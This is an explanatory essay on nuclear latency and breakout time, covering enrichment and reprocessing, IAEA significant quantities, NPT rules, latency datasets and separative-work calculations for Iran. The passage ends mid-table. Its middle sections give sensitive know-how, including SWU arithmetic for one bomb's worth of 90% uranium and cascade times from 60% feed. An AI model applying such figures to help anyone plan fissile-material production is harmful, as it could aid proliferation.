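# Nuclear latency and breakout time, and whether automated AI research can be measured the same way

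## Enrichment, reprocessing and the idea of latent capability

Nuclear latency is the ability of a country without nuclear weapons to build one quickly if it chose to. It comes mostly from civil industry. A country that makes its own fuel for power reactors, or recovers plutonium from used fuel, has plants that could also produce the explosive material for a bomb, whether or not its government wants one. Analysts usually measure how close a country is by its breakout time, which is how long its existing plants and stocks would take to yield enough material for one weapon. In 2015 Iran and six world powers built an agreement around a breakout time of one year.

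In the 1940s, the people drafting American plans for international control of atomic energy already feared that governments would misuse civil power programmes for military ends, according to *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014), a report on a workshop of specialists in Washington.

It remains unsettled when a capacity that harms nobody by itself counts as a danger, and whether time is a good unit for that danger. The central question in the book chapter *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* is how quickly a government could develop a weapon from the expertise and technology it already has. The chapter attributes the poor answers so far to a split among researchers. Political scientists have often ignored the technology of the fuel cycle, while the technical literature has often ignored the politics that decides whether a government can complete such a project. People now ask the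 same questions about AI systems that can do AI research. A developer may run these systems for ordinary, lawful work but could also use them to build far more capable successors, perhaps faster than outsiders could respond.

### Two routes to fissile material

Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, list five requirements for a usable nuclear weapon: explosive material, a working device built around it, a vehicle to deliver it, a military organisation able to handle it, and a policy covering all of these. Analysts watch the material most closely. It is the main constraint on building weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and Levite and Dalton add that outsiders can observe and count it better than the other requirements. The participants in Pilat's workshop thought work on the device was a useful sign of a government's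 intentions, but one that outsiders can rarely see and can easily misread.

Fissile material for weapons means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Both can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. They have to be produced, because natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) that sustains the reaction, and plutonium occurs naturally only in traces. Almost all the rest of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

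Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. It is hard to separate chemically from uranium-238 because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. However, uranium-235 is slightly lighter, with three fewer neutrons per atom. Holdren's May 2026 explainer, *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, describes how centrifuges exploit this difference. Operators turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and feed it into rotors that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. That gas passes to the next centrifuge, while the poorer gas returns to the previous one. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

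Four levels of enrichment recur in policy documents such as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress:

| Share of uranium-235 | Material |
|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium |
| Under 5% | Fuel for most power reactors |
| 20% | Some research-reactor fuel; from this level up, uranium counts as highly enriched |
| About 90% | Weapons-grade uranium |

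Enrichment percentages understate how much of the work toward weapons-grade uranium is already done. Separation becomes easier as the uranium becomes more enriched, and by Holdren's figures about 70% of the work is done once it reaches 5%, a level suitable for power reactors. The 20% line is not a clean physical boundary either. Holdren regards a weapon made from 20% uranium as possible in theory but hardly practical. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, treats a weapon made from anything below 20% as technically infeasible, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks uranium somewhat below 20% would work in larger amounts. The disagreement matters more than it used to because several new reactor designs call for fuel between 5% and 20%.

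Civil and military enrichment use the same machines. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that operators can reconfigure a commercial plant to make weapons-grade uranium. *New Video*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants and materials, follows an inspector round a Dutch centrifuge plant. The agency notes that the plant's material and technology could also be used to make weapons-grade uranium. Holdren estimates that fuelling one large power reactor takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges running all year, and that the same machines could enrich enough uranium for more than a dozen weapons a year. A plant too small to fuel a single power station can therefore be large enough for a weapons programme.

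The plutonium route requires a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. Part of that plutonium is still in the fuel when the operator removes it. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the rest of the used fuel. A country may want to do this for civil reasons, since plutonium can be reused as reactor fuel.

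The Union of Concerned Scientists rates separating plutonium from uranium as easier than enrichment, because the two are different elements and established chemical methods can separate them. Holdren calls reprocessing technology more demanding than enrichment, more dangerous and harder to conceal. Both can be right, because the chemistry is familiar but used fuel is so radioactive that the work must be done behind heavy shielding with remote-handling equipment. Japan has had reprocessing capability since the 1970s, according to Levite and Dalton. Iran has reactors but no reprocessing plant, so the long argument over its programme has been mostly about uranium.

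### What counts as one bomb's worth

To judge how much missing material should alarm inspectors, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which one can no longer rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. The amount is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, and both figures allow for losses in processing.

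Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the IAEA uses significant quantities to set how often inspectors visit, and warns against the common reading of them as the minimum a bomb requires. Inspectors must visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between two visits, so a smaller quantity means more visits. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. If the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore describes as chronically short, and the change would set off a political fight among the member states. Every breakout time therefore depends on a figure that is partly an administrative compromise.

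### What the treaty permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968, separates the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others. The other states promise in Article II not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with those promises.

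Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. According to an RSIS commentary, it allows countries without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium for civil purposes, as Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan do. One proposal would confine enrichment plants to the five weapon states that the treaty recognises. In the commentary's view, this would deepen the inequality between members with and without nuclear weapons, and make buyers even more dependent on Russia, which already holds over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity. The commentary also argues that there is no fair basis for denying newcomers the enrichment capability that Japan already has.

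IAEA inspections address a narrower question than whether a state might build a weapon. They check that the state has declared all its nuclear material and diverted none of it, and they provide credible assurance of this, not certainty. The agency's analysts also map the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material. By the agency's definition, this analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of them. The IAEA also has only a limited mandate over weapons work that does not directly involve nuclear material, an issue that one participant raised at Pilat's workshop.

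A government can therefore declare all its nuclear material, admit all inspectors, keep adding centrifuges and enriched uranium, and come close to a weapon without breaking its treaty commitments. Levite and Dalton describe a strategy that relies on this, in which a state stays within the treaty's legal bounds, or at least never clearly outside them, while weakening the norms behind them. Participants at the Washington workshop recognised that the treaty allows such conduct, and one argued that allowing it had been essential to the treaty's entry into force and wide acceptance.

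Article X of the NPT allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iranian members of parliament were debating that step in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). How much the notice period protects other states depends on the departing state's latency, meaning how close it already is to being able to build a weapon.

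### Latency, hedging and breakout time

Latency is a capability that states have to varying degrees. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes it as a spectrum, with a uranium mine and a small research reactor towards the bottom and large-scale enrichment or reprocessing, relevant explosives expertise and suitable missiles towards the top. In practice, the usual marker is a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. A state with such a plant could build a bomb relatively quickly, in "perhaps just a few months" by Fuhrmann's estimate in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025).

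Hedging is deliberate latency, in which a government keeps the option to build a weapon without deciding to build one. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* places it between pursuing weapons and abandoning a weapons programme. Two countries could own identical centrifuge halls, one to fuel its power stations and the other as a hedge, and an inventory of the machines would not show which country was hedging.

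Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capability that accumulates without any plan for a weapon. They call a hedging country a "threshold state" once it could have a device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Most of the literature, however, uses "latency" for the capability regardless of motive. This broader definition is more practical because an outsider can apply it without knowing what a government wants.

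Judgments about which governments want nuclear weapons have often been wrong. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that few of the states experts believed to be seeking nuclear weapons ever acquired them, partly because many had little or no desire to. In Levite's view, intelligence estimates and later scholarship read an alarming purpose into nuclear activity that had other motives. This is a fair argument for measuring capability, but intent still matters. The RSIS commentary recommends putting more effort into reducing the desire for weapons than into curbing latency, and cites Japan as a country that has had the capability for decades without building nuclear weapons.

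Breakout time, which measures one part of the capability, is the time needed to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade material from existing plants and stocks. Turning that material into a working explosive device takes additional time, called the weaponization time. Outsiders know much less about this second period. Holdren reports that respectable estimates of Iran's weaponization time range from a month to a year.

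Press reports often use "breakout time" for the whole path to a usable weapon, and specialists sometimes do too. Levite and Dalton switch within a few lines from breakout time to "the time to acquire nuclear weapons". By US estimates in 2022, confusing the two would have understated Iran's time to a bomb by most of a year. The Congressional Research Service records that in March a State Department official said Iran needed as little as one week to produce the material for a weapon. In April, another official said the remaining weaponization work would take about a year.

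Adding the two periods together can also be a mistake. If a country can do both kinds of work at once, as US intelligence assumed of Iran in 2015, the total time is the longer of the two periods. On that assumption, the whole process would have taken Iran about a year both under the 2015 agreement, when breakout time was also a year, and in 2022, when breakout time had shrunk to a week.

Breakout time also assumes that a government would use plants the inspectors already know about. It might instead make its fissile material at secret plants, a route sometimes called sneakout. The IAEA overhauled its methods in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states that had accepted full inspection. Levite and Dalton expect secrecy to lengthen the work, but think it extremely difficult to estimate by how much. The US government long judged that Iran would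 be more likely to use covert plants than known ones. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether that is still the US view, and neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of secret production. If the old judgement was right, estimates of Iran's breakout time measured a route that Iran would probably not have taken.

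## How analysts decide which countries are latent

In September 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the agency's General Conference that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. If they also had the fissile material, he said, everyone else would be relying mainly on their good intentions. People who repeated the figure tended to leave out the condition about fissile material. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected examples in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010). Greenpeace announced in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months, and in 2007 the Austrian government spoke of about 40 countries with the technical capability.

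The number of countries considered latent depends on what an analyst measures. Some researchers add up industrial resources, some estimate how long a weapons project would take, and others count enrichment and reprocessing plants. The researchers' lists differ even on North Korea.

### Counting industrial resources

Stephen Meyer's 1984 book *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* set the pattern for the first approach. Meyer listed ten things a country would need for a basic weapons programme, including uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nitric acid and electricity. National statistics do not record how many people understand explosives or reactor physics, so Meyer used stand-ins. A country that had run a research reactor for three years counted as having nuclear engineers. A country that manufactured cars, or assembled them and also made radios and television sets, counted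 as having specialists in explosives and electronics. According to Sagan, Meyer found that 34 countries had the latent capability in 1982.

Richard Stoll updated the data in the 1990s and found 48 such countries in 1992. Much of the increase came from his assumption that any country could buy uranium on the world market, whereas Meyer had required uranium deposits at home. Stoll concluded that a country on the list was "in essence self-sufficient" and that others might find it impossible to deny it nuclear weapons.

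The version that later statistical studies took up came from Jo and Gartzke (2007), who wanted to explain why some countries start weapons programmes and why some finish them. They cut Meyer's list to seven items, dropping indicators such as cement production and mining because too many countries could meet them. Their data notes, *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006), give the evidence they accepted for each item:

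| Resource | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Known uranium deposits, or uranium already produced |
| Metallurgists | Production of crude steel or aluminium |
| Chemical engineers | Production of nitric or sulphuric acid |
| Nitric acid for explosives | Production of non-organic nitrogen fertiliser |
| Nuclear engineers | Three years of running a reactor |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | Production of vehicles and of radios or televisions |
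| Electricity | At least 200 megawatts of capacity, or an equivalent output |

A country gets one point for each of the seven indicators, so scores run from zero to seven. Jo and Gartzke scored 192 countries for the years up to 2002. They report that their index has a correlation of 0.987 with Meyer's and 0.910 with Stoll's. These correlations are weak evidence that any of the three indexes is right, because the indexes share most of their indicators and would share most of their mistakes.

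Sagan compared the scores with countries whose nuclear history was already known. The IAEA had discovered that North Korea removed fuel rods containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor between 1989 and 1991, yet Stoll's data classed the country as incapable of building a weapon in 1992. Jo and Gartzke's data still put North Korea below full capability in 2001, five years before it tested a weapon, because they showed it lacking chemical engineers, nitric acid and explosives specialists. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them, and still held at least 450 kg of highly enriched uranium in 2002, but it also fell short of a full score because the statistics showed too little chemical industry. Trinidad and Tobago, which had no uranium and no reactor, scored five of the seven points in 2001, one more than North Korea.

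These odd results arise because the index weights every item equally, so a country loses as much for lacking a fertiliser industry as for lacking a reactor. A government that wants a bomb badly enough can import acid or train chemists. Fissile material is much harder to obtain, but the index does not include it. A country with a uranium deposit gets the same point whether or not it can enrich the uranium.

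*Introducing ν-CLEAR* (Smith and Spaniel 2020) replaces the equal weighting of indicators with weights estimated by item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method treats each indicator like an exam question and uses the pattern of answers to estimate how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. It also gives every country's score a margin of error, which the older indexes lacked. The estimated weights are an improvement, but they can't make up for information missing from the indicators.

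The measurement problem also affected arguments about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several political scientists took a rise in the count of capable countries to nearly 50 as evidence that controls on nuclear technology had failed. Jo and Gartzke wrote that enthusiasm for the treaty "appears to be misplaced", since the spread of technology outweighed the treaty's restraining effect. Sagan objected that they had no direct measure of that spread. Their variable for it was the logarithm of the number of years since 1938, which rises every year whatever the treaty does, so it cannot show that the treaty helped the technology to spread.

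### Timing the project

Engineers approached the question differently, asking how long the work would take. The best-known early attempt is *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 book by a team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. Its main warning was that many countries would soon be able to come close to a bomb without violating their agreements. The team sorted countries without nuclear weapons into three classes, which Sagan sets out as follows:

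| Position in 1977 | Countries | Time to a first bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nuclear industry and access to fissile material | Nine, including Japan, West Germany and South Africa | 1 year |
| A reactor, but no fissile material outside reactors and used fuel | Fifteen, including Israel, Pakistan and Iran | 4 years |
| No nuclear industry | All others | 6 years or more |

The one-year figure covers four jobs done at the same time: turning the fissile material into metal, designing the weapon, making its parts, and preparing and carrying out a test. Countries in the middle class would first need a reprocessing plant, which the team expected to take four years. It assumed that the four jobs could be done during construction, adding nothing to the total. Sagan points out that the team never explained how a country could make plutonium metal before it had a plant to separate the plutonium.

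The team called its figures rough approximations based on American experience. According to Sagan, this meant assuming that every government would be as competent as the American one, would work as urgently as the United States had in wartime and the Cold War, and would face no domestic resistance to the project. The six-year estimate also assumed that foreign suppliers would keep selling the technology. They became less willing to do so, partly because the book itself had raised alarm.

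Later history provides a rough check on the list. By the dates in Jo and Gartzke's codebook, South Africa had its first weapon in 1979, two years after the book put it one year away. Pakistan, which the book put four years away, took ten, although it had started its programme in 1972. The book also placed Israel in the four-year class, among countries that would first need to build a reprocessing plant, but Israel probably already had the bomb, since the codebook dates its capability to 1966. Of the 24 countries in the two upper classes, only these three have ever built nuclear weapons. This does not refute the timelines, which apply only once a government has decided to go ahead, but it does show that they are little help in predicting which governments will.

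*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is far more detailed. It treats the bomb as an industrial project and estimates the time, labour, energy and money each task would take, both at a normal pace and in a hurry. Some tasks can't start until others are finished. Project-management methods can identify the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date, and extra money and people shorten the project only if they go to tasks on that chain.

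As Sagan describes it, the model has 196 tasks. It begins with 120 tonnes of yellowcake, the uranium concentrate that mills produce from ore. Producing a first batch of six weapons takes about 338 weeks (six and a half years) at a normal pace, or 260 weeks (five years) in a crash programme. With Iran in mind, Harney's team also modelled a country that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it already has a prototype enrichment plant. That country would need 216 weeks, about four years, to produce its first weapon. Breakout times for Iran have been far shorter, partly because they cover only the time needed to produce the material for one bomb.

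Sagan thinks these estimates could be wrong in either direction and that it is hard to tell which error is larger. They assume an efficient organisation, which would make them too short for many countries. They also assume American peacetime thoroughness, which could make them too long. The schedule allows 24 weeks to verify the speed of the gun mechanism that fires one piece of uranium into another, 24 weeks for a mock-up to check that the weapon fits its delivery vehicle, and 40 weeks to finalise the design. A government could skip much of this if it was content with a crude device or had bought a ready-made design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The model also leaves out the possibility that a government might finish most of the weapon work in secret before it had any enriched uranium.

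The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used the historical record instead. Its *Nuclear Proliferation Technology Trends Analysis* (2005) gathered what was known about national attempts at each technology, including the ones that failed. Sagan reproduces the results, of which these are the most relevant:

| Technology | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded | Average time to a pilot plant | Average time to significant production |
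|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge enrichment | 18 | 7 | 8 years | 14 years |
| Gaseous diffusion enrichment | 6 | 5 | None given | 6 years |
| Electromagnetic enrichment | 11 | 1 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 6 years | 10 years |

The engineering estimates look short compared with these averages. Countries took ten years on average to reach significant production by reprocessing, while Wohlstetter's team allowed four years for building a plant. Centrifuges alone took an average of 14 years, more than twice Harney's estimate for a whole project at a normal pace. The failures matter as much as the delays, and 11 of the 18 countries interested in centrifuges never got a production programme to work.

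The averages are flawed too, because they mix rich industrial states with poor ones and urgent programmes with unhurried ones. The three-year figure for electromagnetic enrichment rests on one successful country. The laboratory noted that the time varied widely and depended heavily on foreign help and a country's industrial development. It nevertheless called its figures representative of current efforts, which Sagan considers incautious. Export controls have tightened, so countries that start later face obstacles that earlier ones did not, though smuggling networks and new technology may help them.

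### Counting the plants

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) classifies a country as latent if it has at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant, since these plants can make fissile material. It does not use industrial statistics or schedules. For the years from 1939 to 2012, it identifies 31 countries with the capacity to build nuclear weapons, ten of which went on to acquire them.

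To build the *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, researchers started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to manage enrichment or reprocessing. For each country, they searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources. They included an enrichment or reprocessing plant if at least two independent sources confirmed it and construction had begun, even if it never ran. They excluded 38 countries because at least five sources indicated that each had never pursued such a plant. Two technologies at one site count as two plants, and a plant that moves counts again at its new location. Each entry also records the plant's dates, size and method, whether it served military purposes, whether construction began in secret, and whether inspectors or foreign suppliers were involved. The first edition had 241 plants, and a later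 public copy (Fuhrmann, 2016) has 253.

Stoll's count of capable countries rose to 48 by 1992, but the number of countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants has stayed roughly level since the early 1970s. In the peak year, 1987, 22 countries were running 99 plants. Steel, fertiliser and car factories spread much faster than centrifuges did. The plant count also excludes some implausible candidates, such as Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela, which had the highest possible score on Jo and Gartzke's index in 2001 but could not make fissile material.

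Other researchers who start from fissile material reach similar totals. In *Hedging Our Bets* (2019), Whitlark and Mehta require a working enrichment or reprocessing capability and count 32 countries. According to a review by Lodgaard, Fuhrmann's 2024 book *Influence without Arms* separates partial latency, the ability to make only gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory, from full latency, the ability to make enough for at least one bomb. Thirteen countries reached only partial latency, ten reached full latency, and another ten built weapons.

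The grades matter because the simple test counts countries with very little capacity. Algeria qualifies with one laboratory-scale plant, as does Yugoslavia, which could separate plutonium only in small amounts. In 2010, Nelson and Sprecher proposed a stricter rule that counts only non-nuclear states with large-scale plants for making nuclear fuel. Only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands meet it. The rule excludes trivial cases, but it also excludes South Africa, which has built nuclear bombs.

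All ten countries that acquired nuclear weapons are on Fuhrmann and Tkach's list, but this is not strong evidence that the list can predict who will build them. A bomb requires fissile material, so any country that made its own was bound to appear. In many cases the plant was part of the weapons programme from the start, so it gave no separate warning. Of the 31 countries listed, 22 built at least one plant with a military purpose, and 21 built at least one in secret. The dataset can include only the secret plants that later became known.

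### Time as a range of outcomes

A plant count shows which countries have got past the hardest step, but not how long they would take to build a weapon. Sweeney, Slanker and colleagues at Texas A&M University set out to estimate that time in *Quantifying Nuclear Weapons Latency* (2009). They define latency as the time a country would need to develop nuclear weapons, given its technology, resources and the priority it gives the programme. Sweeney's 2014 dissertation, *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, describes the finished tool, which produces a range of possible times.

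The tool is a simulation called a stochastic Petri net. The analyst draws the project as a network in which each activity can start only when the ones it depends on are complete, and gives each activity a range of possible durations. The computer then simulates the project many times, picking durations at random from those ranges. This produces a probability distribution of completion times, which is more useful to a government than a single estimate because it shows the chance of an early finish. A project that takes five years on average could still finish in two years in one run out of ten.

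Because real weapons programmes are too few and too secret for experiments, Sweeney checked the tool against the American wartime project and then against Pakistan and South Africa. A. Q. Khan changed Pakistan's route to the bomb, but in the simulation this, surprisingly, may have made little difference to how long it took. Sweeney also used the tool to project that commercial enrichment or either of two kinds of reprocessing would shorten South Korea's time to a weapon. Charlton, in *A Nuclear Weapons Latency Computational Tool*, sees such comparisons as the main use of the method, because an official can test how much a proposed sale of nuclear technology would change the estimate even if the estimate itself is unreliable.

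The Texas A&M group also wanted to include motives. NSSPI's *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a project description from the university's nuclear security institute, describes quantifying a state's motivations and its willingness to spend resources on a weapon. However, the tool assumes that the government has already decided to build one, so motives affect only which route it takes and how much effort it makes. The tool also assumes that the analyst knows the possible routes and can estimate how long each activity takes. Sweeney tried adding a formula for the choice of route, which weighs features a government might care about, and found that it might improve accuracy in certain cases but required many more assumptions.

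### What no single measure captures

Sagan attributes much of the confusion to researchers using one name for two things. Self-sufficiency is a country's long-run ability to pursue a bomb without help. Latency is how quickly it could build one from where it stands now. Meyer's and Stoll's lists come closer to measuring self-sufficiency, which has never mattered much in practice because no country has built the bomb alone. Even the United States and the Soviet Union drew on German scientists, allies or spies. Foreign help is also common in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, where 27 of the 31 countries built at least one plant with help that a foreign government had approved. That figure excludes unauthorised private sales.

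Sagan also thinks a single general measure of latency is probably a "chimera". Two countries with identical plants may take very different times to reach a weapon, partly because their goals differ. Outside observers often say that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in six months to a year, while a Japanese government study reportedly put the time at three to five years. Both estimates could be correct, because the study assumed a new reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a warhead small enough for a missile.

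Measures based on the bottleneck, the plants that make fissile material, still fit the known cases better than measures of general industrial capacity. A government can buy or improvise most of the other inputs, so their absence from national statistics is weak evidence that it could not build a weapon. But a bottleneck measure works best for ruling countries out. It cannot show which of the remaining governments will try to build a weapon, or how well they will do it.

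How well states run a nuclear weapons programme depends heavily on politics. In Egypt in the 1960s, President Nasser gave the programme little money, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival. Sagan cites work by the political scientist Jacques Hymans suggesting that highly personal dictatorships are bad at running such programmes. In Romania, the president's wife ran the programme and chose scientists largely for their willingness to support her bid for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. But Iraq turned out after the 1991 Gulf War to be much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated, even though Saddam Hussein's regime had many of the same faults, including officials too frightened to report failures.

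A few researchers have tried to model how a country decides whether to pursue a weapon. *Probabilistic Analysis of a Country's Program to Acquire Nuclear Weapons* combines the uncertain time between a programme's stages with the choices each decision-maker would make under domestic and foreign pressure. *Assessing State Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2010), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, estimates how likely a country is to pursue a weapon from its politics, economy, security and national identity, and illustrates the method on a generic country. Such models make an analyst's assumptions visible, so others can challenge them. But someone must still judge what a foreign leadership wants, and experts have often judged that badly.

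## How breakout time is calculated

A breakout calculation assumes that a country has decided to make weapons-grade uranium, whatever its motives. According to the Congressional Research Service, the result depends on the country's enrichment capacity and on the mass and enrichment level of the uranium it feeds into its centrifuges. Capacity is the number of working centrifuges multiplied by the yearly output of each.

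Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The time needed to produce a batch of enriched uranium, in years, is the number of SWU the batch requires divided by the number the centrifuges together perform in a year.

### The formula and the division

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into a product that is richer in uranium-235 and a waste stream that is poorer in it. Engineers call the waste "tails". It always contains some uranium-235, and the operator can choose how much. The separative work is

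W = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

The table defines the symbols and gives their values for one significant quantity made from natural uranium.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Mass of product | 27.8 kg, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| p | Share of uranium-235 in the product | 0.90 |
| F | Mass of feed | About 8,010 kg |
| f | Share of uranium-235 in the feed | 0.00711 |
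| T | Mass of tails | About 7,980 kg |
| t | Share of uranium-235 in the tails | 0.004 |
| W | Separative work | About 4,740 SWU |

V is called the value function. For any share x of uranium-235,

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to being purely one or the other. W therefore measures how much better sorted the product and tails are, taken together, than the feed was. The masses follow from the fact that all the uranium that goes in must come out:

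F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P

The physicist Richard Garwin put this formula into a spreadsheet, which Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute used to show how the public could check claims about Iran. For natural uranium and tails of 0.4%, the spreadsheet gives 170.42 SWU per kilogram of 90% product, or about 4,740 SWU for 27.8 kg. With tails of 0.3%, the total would be closer to 5,400 SWU. Policy papers commonly use a round figure of 5,000 SWU.

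The time is then

Time in years = W / (N × s)

where N is the number of centrifuges and s is the output of each in SWU a year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, worked through the Iranian case in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from 2015. Iran then had about 9,000 working IR-1s, its first-generation centrifuge, and Heinonen credited each with 1 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 of a year, or between six and seven months. The 2015 agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 of these machines, and 5,000 divided by 5,060 is almost exactly a year.

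The Wisconsin Project, an American research group, also estimated a year for 5,060 machines, but with different inputs. It assumed that a bomb needs only 16 kg of finished metal, or 20 kg before processing losses, which takes about 4,000 SWU. It also used a lower output of 0.79 SWU per machine, taken from production data. These two differences cancel out. Combining the smaller bomb with Heinonen's output figure would give nine and a half months, and combining the larger bomb with the Wisconsin Project's figure would give fifteen. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

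### Enriched uranium as stored work

In late 2015, Iran held several tonnes of uranium enriched to about 3.5%, the level of reactor fuel. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, its 9,000 centrifuges could have turned that stock into a bomb's worth of material in 1.6 months, compared with 6.8 months starting from natural uranium. The remaining enrichment would have taken 955 SWU instead of about 4,000, because Iran had already done the other 3,000 or so while making low-enriched uranium over the preceding years. A government can therefore shorten its breakout time by slowly and lawfully building up a stock of enriched uranium.

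Most of the enrichment work comes at the start because natural uranium contains so much uranium-238 that has to be removed. The table shows how quickly the remaining work falls as enrichment rises, with tails of 0.4% throughout. Henderson gives the work for the first three rows, and the fourth is calculated with the same formula.

| Feed | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | Share of the work already done |
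|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 140 | 170.4 | None |
| 3.67% | 26 | 63.3 | 63% |
| 19.75% | 4 | 17.7 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 4.4 | 97% |

Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 20% is most of the work of reaching 90%, because it removes 136 of the 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235. In Henderson's example, a plant does 6,000 SWU a year, not much more than the 2015 agreement allowed. With enough 20% uranium as feed, it could produce a significant quantity every month.

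For 60% uranium, *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) puts the share of work already done even higher, at 99%. Goldston's numbers fit tails of about 20%, which no civil operator would accept but which make sense for someone in a hurry. One bomb's worth then takes only about 63 SWU, which a single group of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, a much newer Iranian model, could do in 25 days. Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project, calculates about 112 SWU per bomb, using more ordinary tails of 0.3% and treating uranium that the IAEA describes as "up to" 60% as 54%. Both figures are far below the 4,000 or 5,000 SWU needed when starting from natural uranium.

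Stored work is useful only if there is enough of it and it is in the right form. A country that has turned its enriched uranium into solid oxide must convert it back to hexafluoride gas. The Wisconsin Project calculated that one bomb would take 1,053 kg of hexafluoride enriched to 3.5%, and that Iran had 8,306 kg in November 2015, enough for about seven bombs. A country with less than one bomb's worth has to make up the difference from natural uranium, which is slow. This is why press reports treated roughly 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium as a threshold. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) assumes a larger bomb and puts the requirement at 1,250 kg of 3.5% material, but only 900 kg at 4.5%. It estimates that the extra percentage point can cut breakout time by 15 to 20%.

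The 2015 agreement capped the stock at 300 kg for this reason. Heinonen warned in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* (2016) that Iran was producing around 100 kg of low-enriched uranium a month. He calculated that if Iran were allowed to keep this uranium, its breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months, even without additional centrifuges.

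### What the estimators disagree about

The IAEA could count Iran's centrifuges, but it did not directly measure the capacity of each one. Analysts inferred the output of an IR-1 centrifuge by dividing the uranium a plant produced by the number of machines that seemed to be running. The Wisconsin Project points out that a rise in production could mean either that the machines had improved or that Iran was running more of them when inspectors were away. Operators could also have held output down on purpose.

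Heinonen and Henderson collected the competing figures in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (2015). American officials reportedly used 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used 0.66. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, had said in 2014 that the machines yielded just under 2 SWU in practice. Heinonen and Henderson presumed that Salehi was counting kilograms of hexafluoride, only about two-thirds of which is uranium, and converted the figure to 1.3. With a 5,000 SWU job and 5,060 machines, simple division gives these times:

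| Assumed output of one IR-1 (SWU a year) | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 0.66 (Iran's figure) | 18 months |
| 0.79 (Wisconsin Project, from production data) | 15 months |
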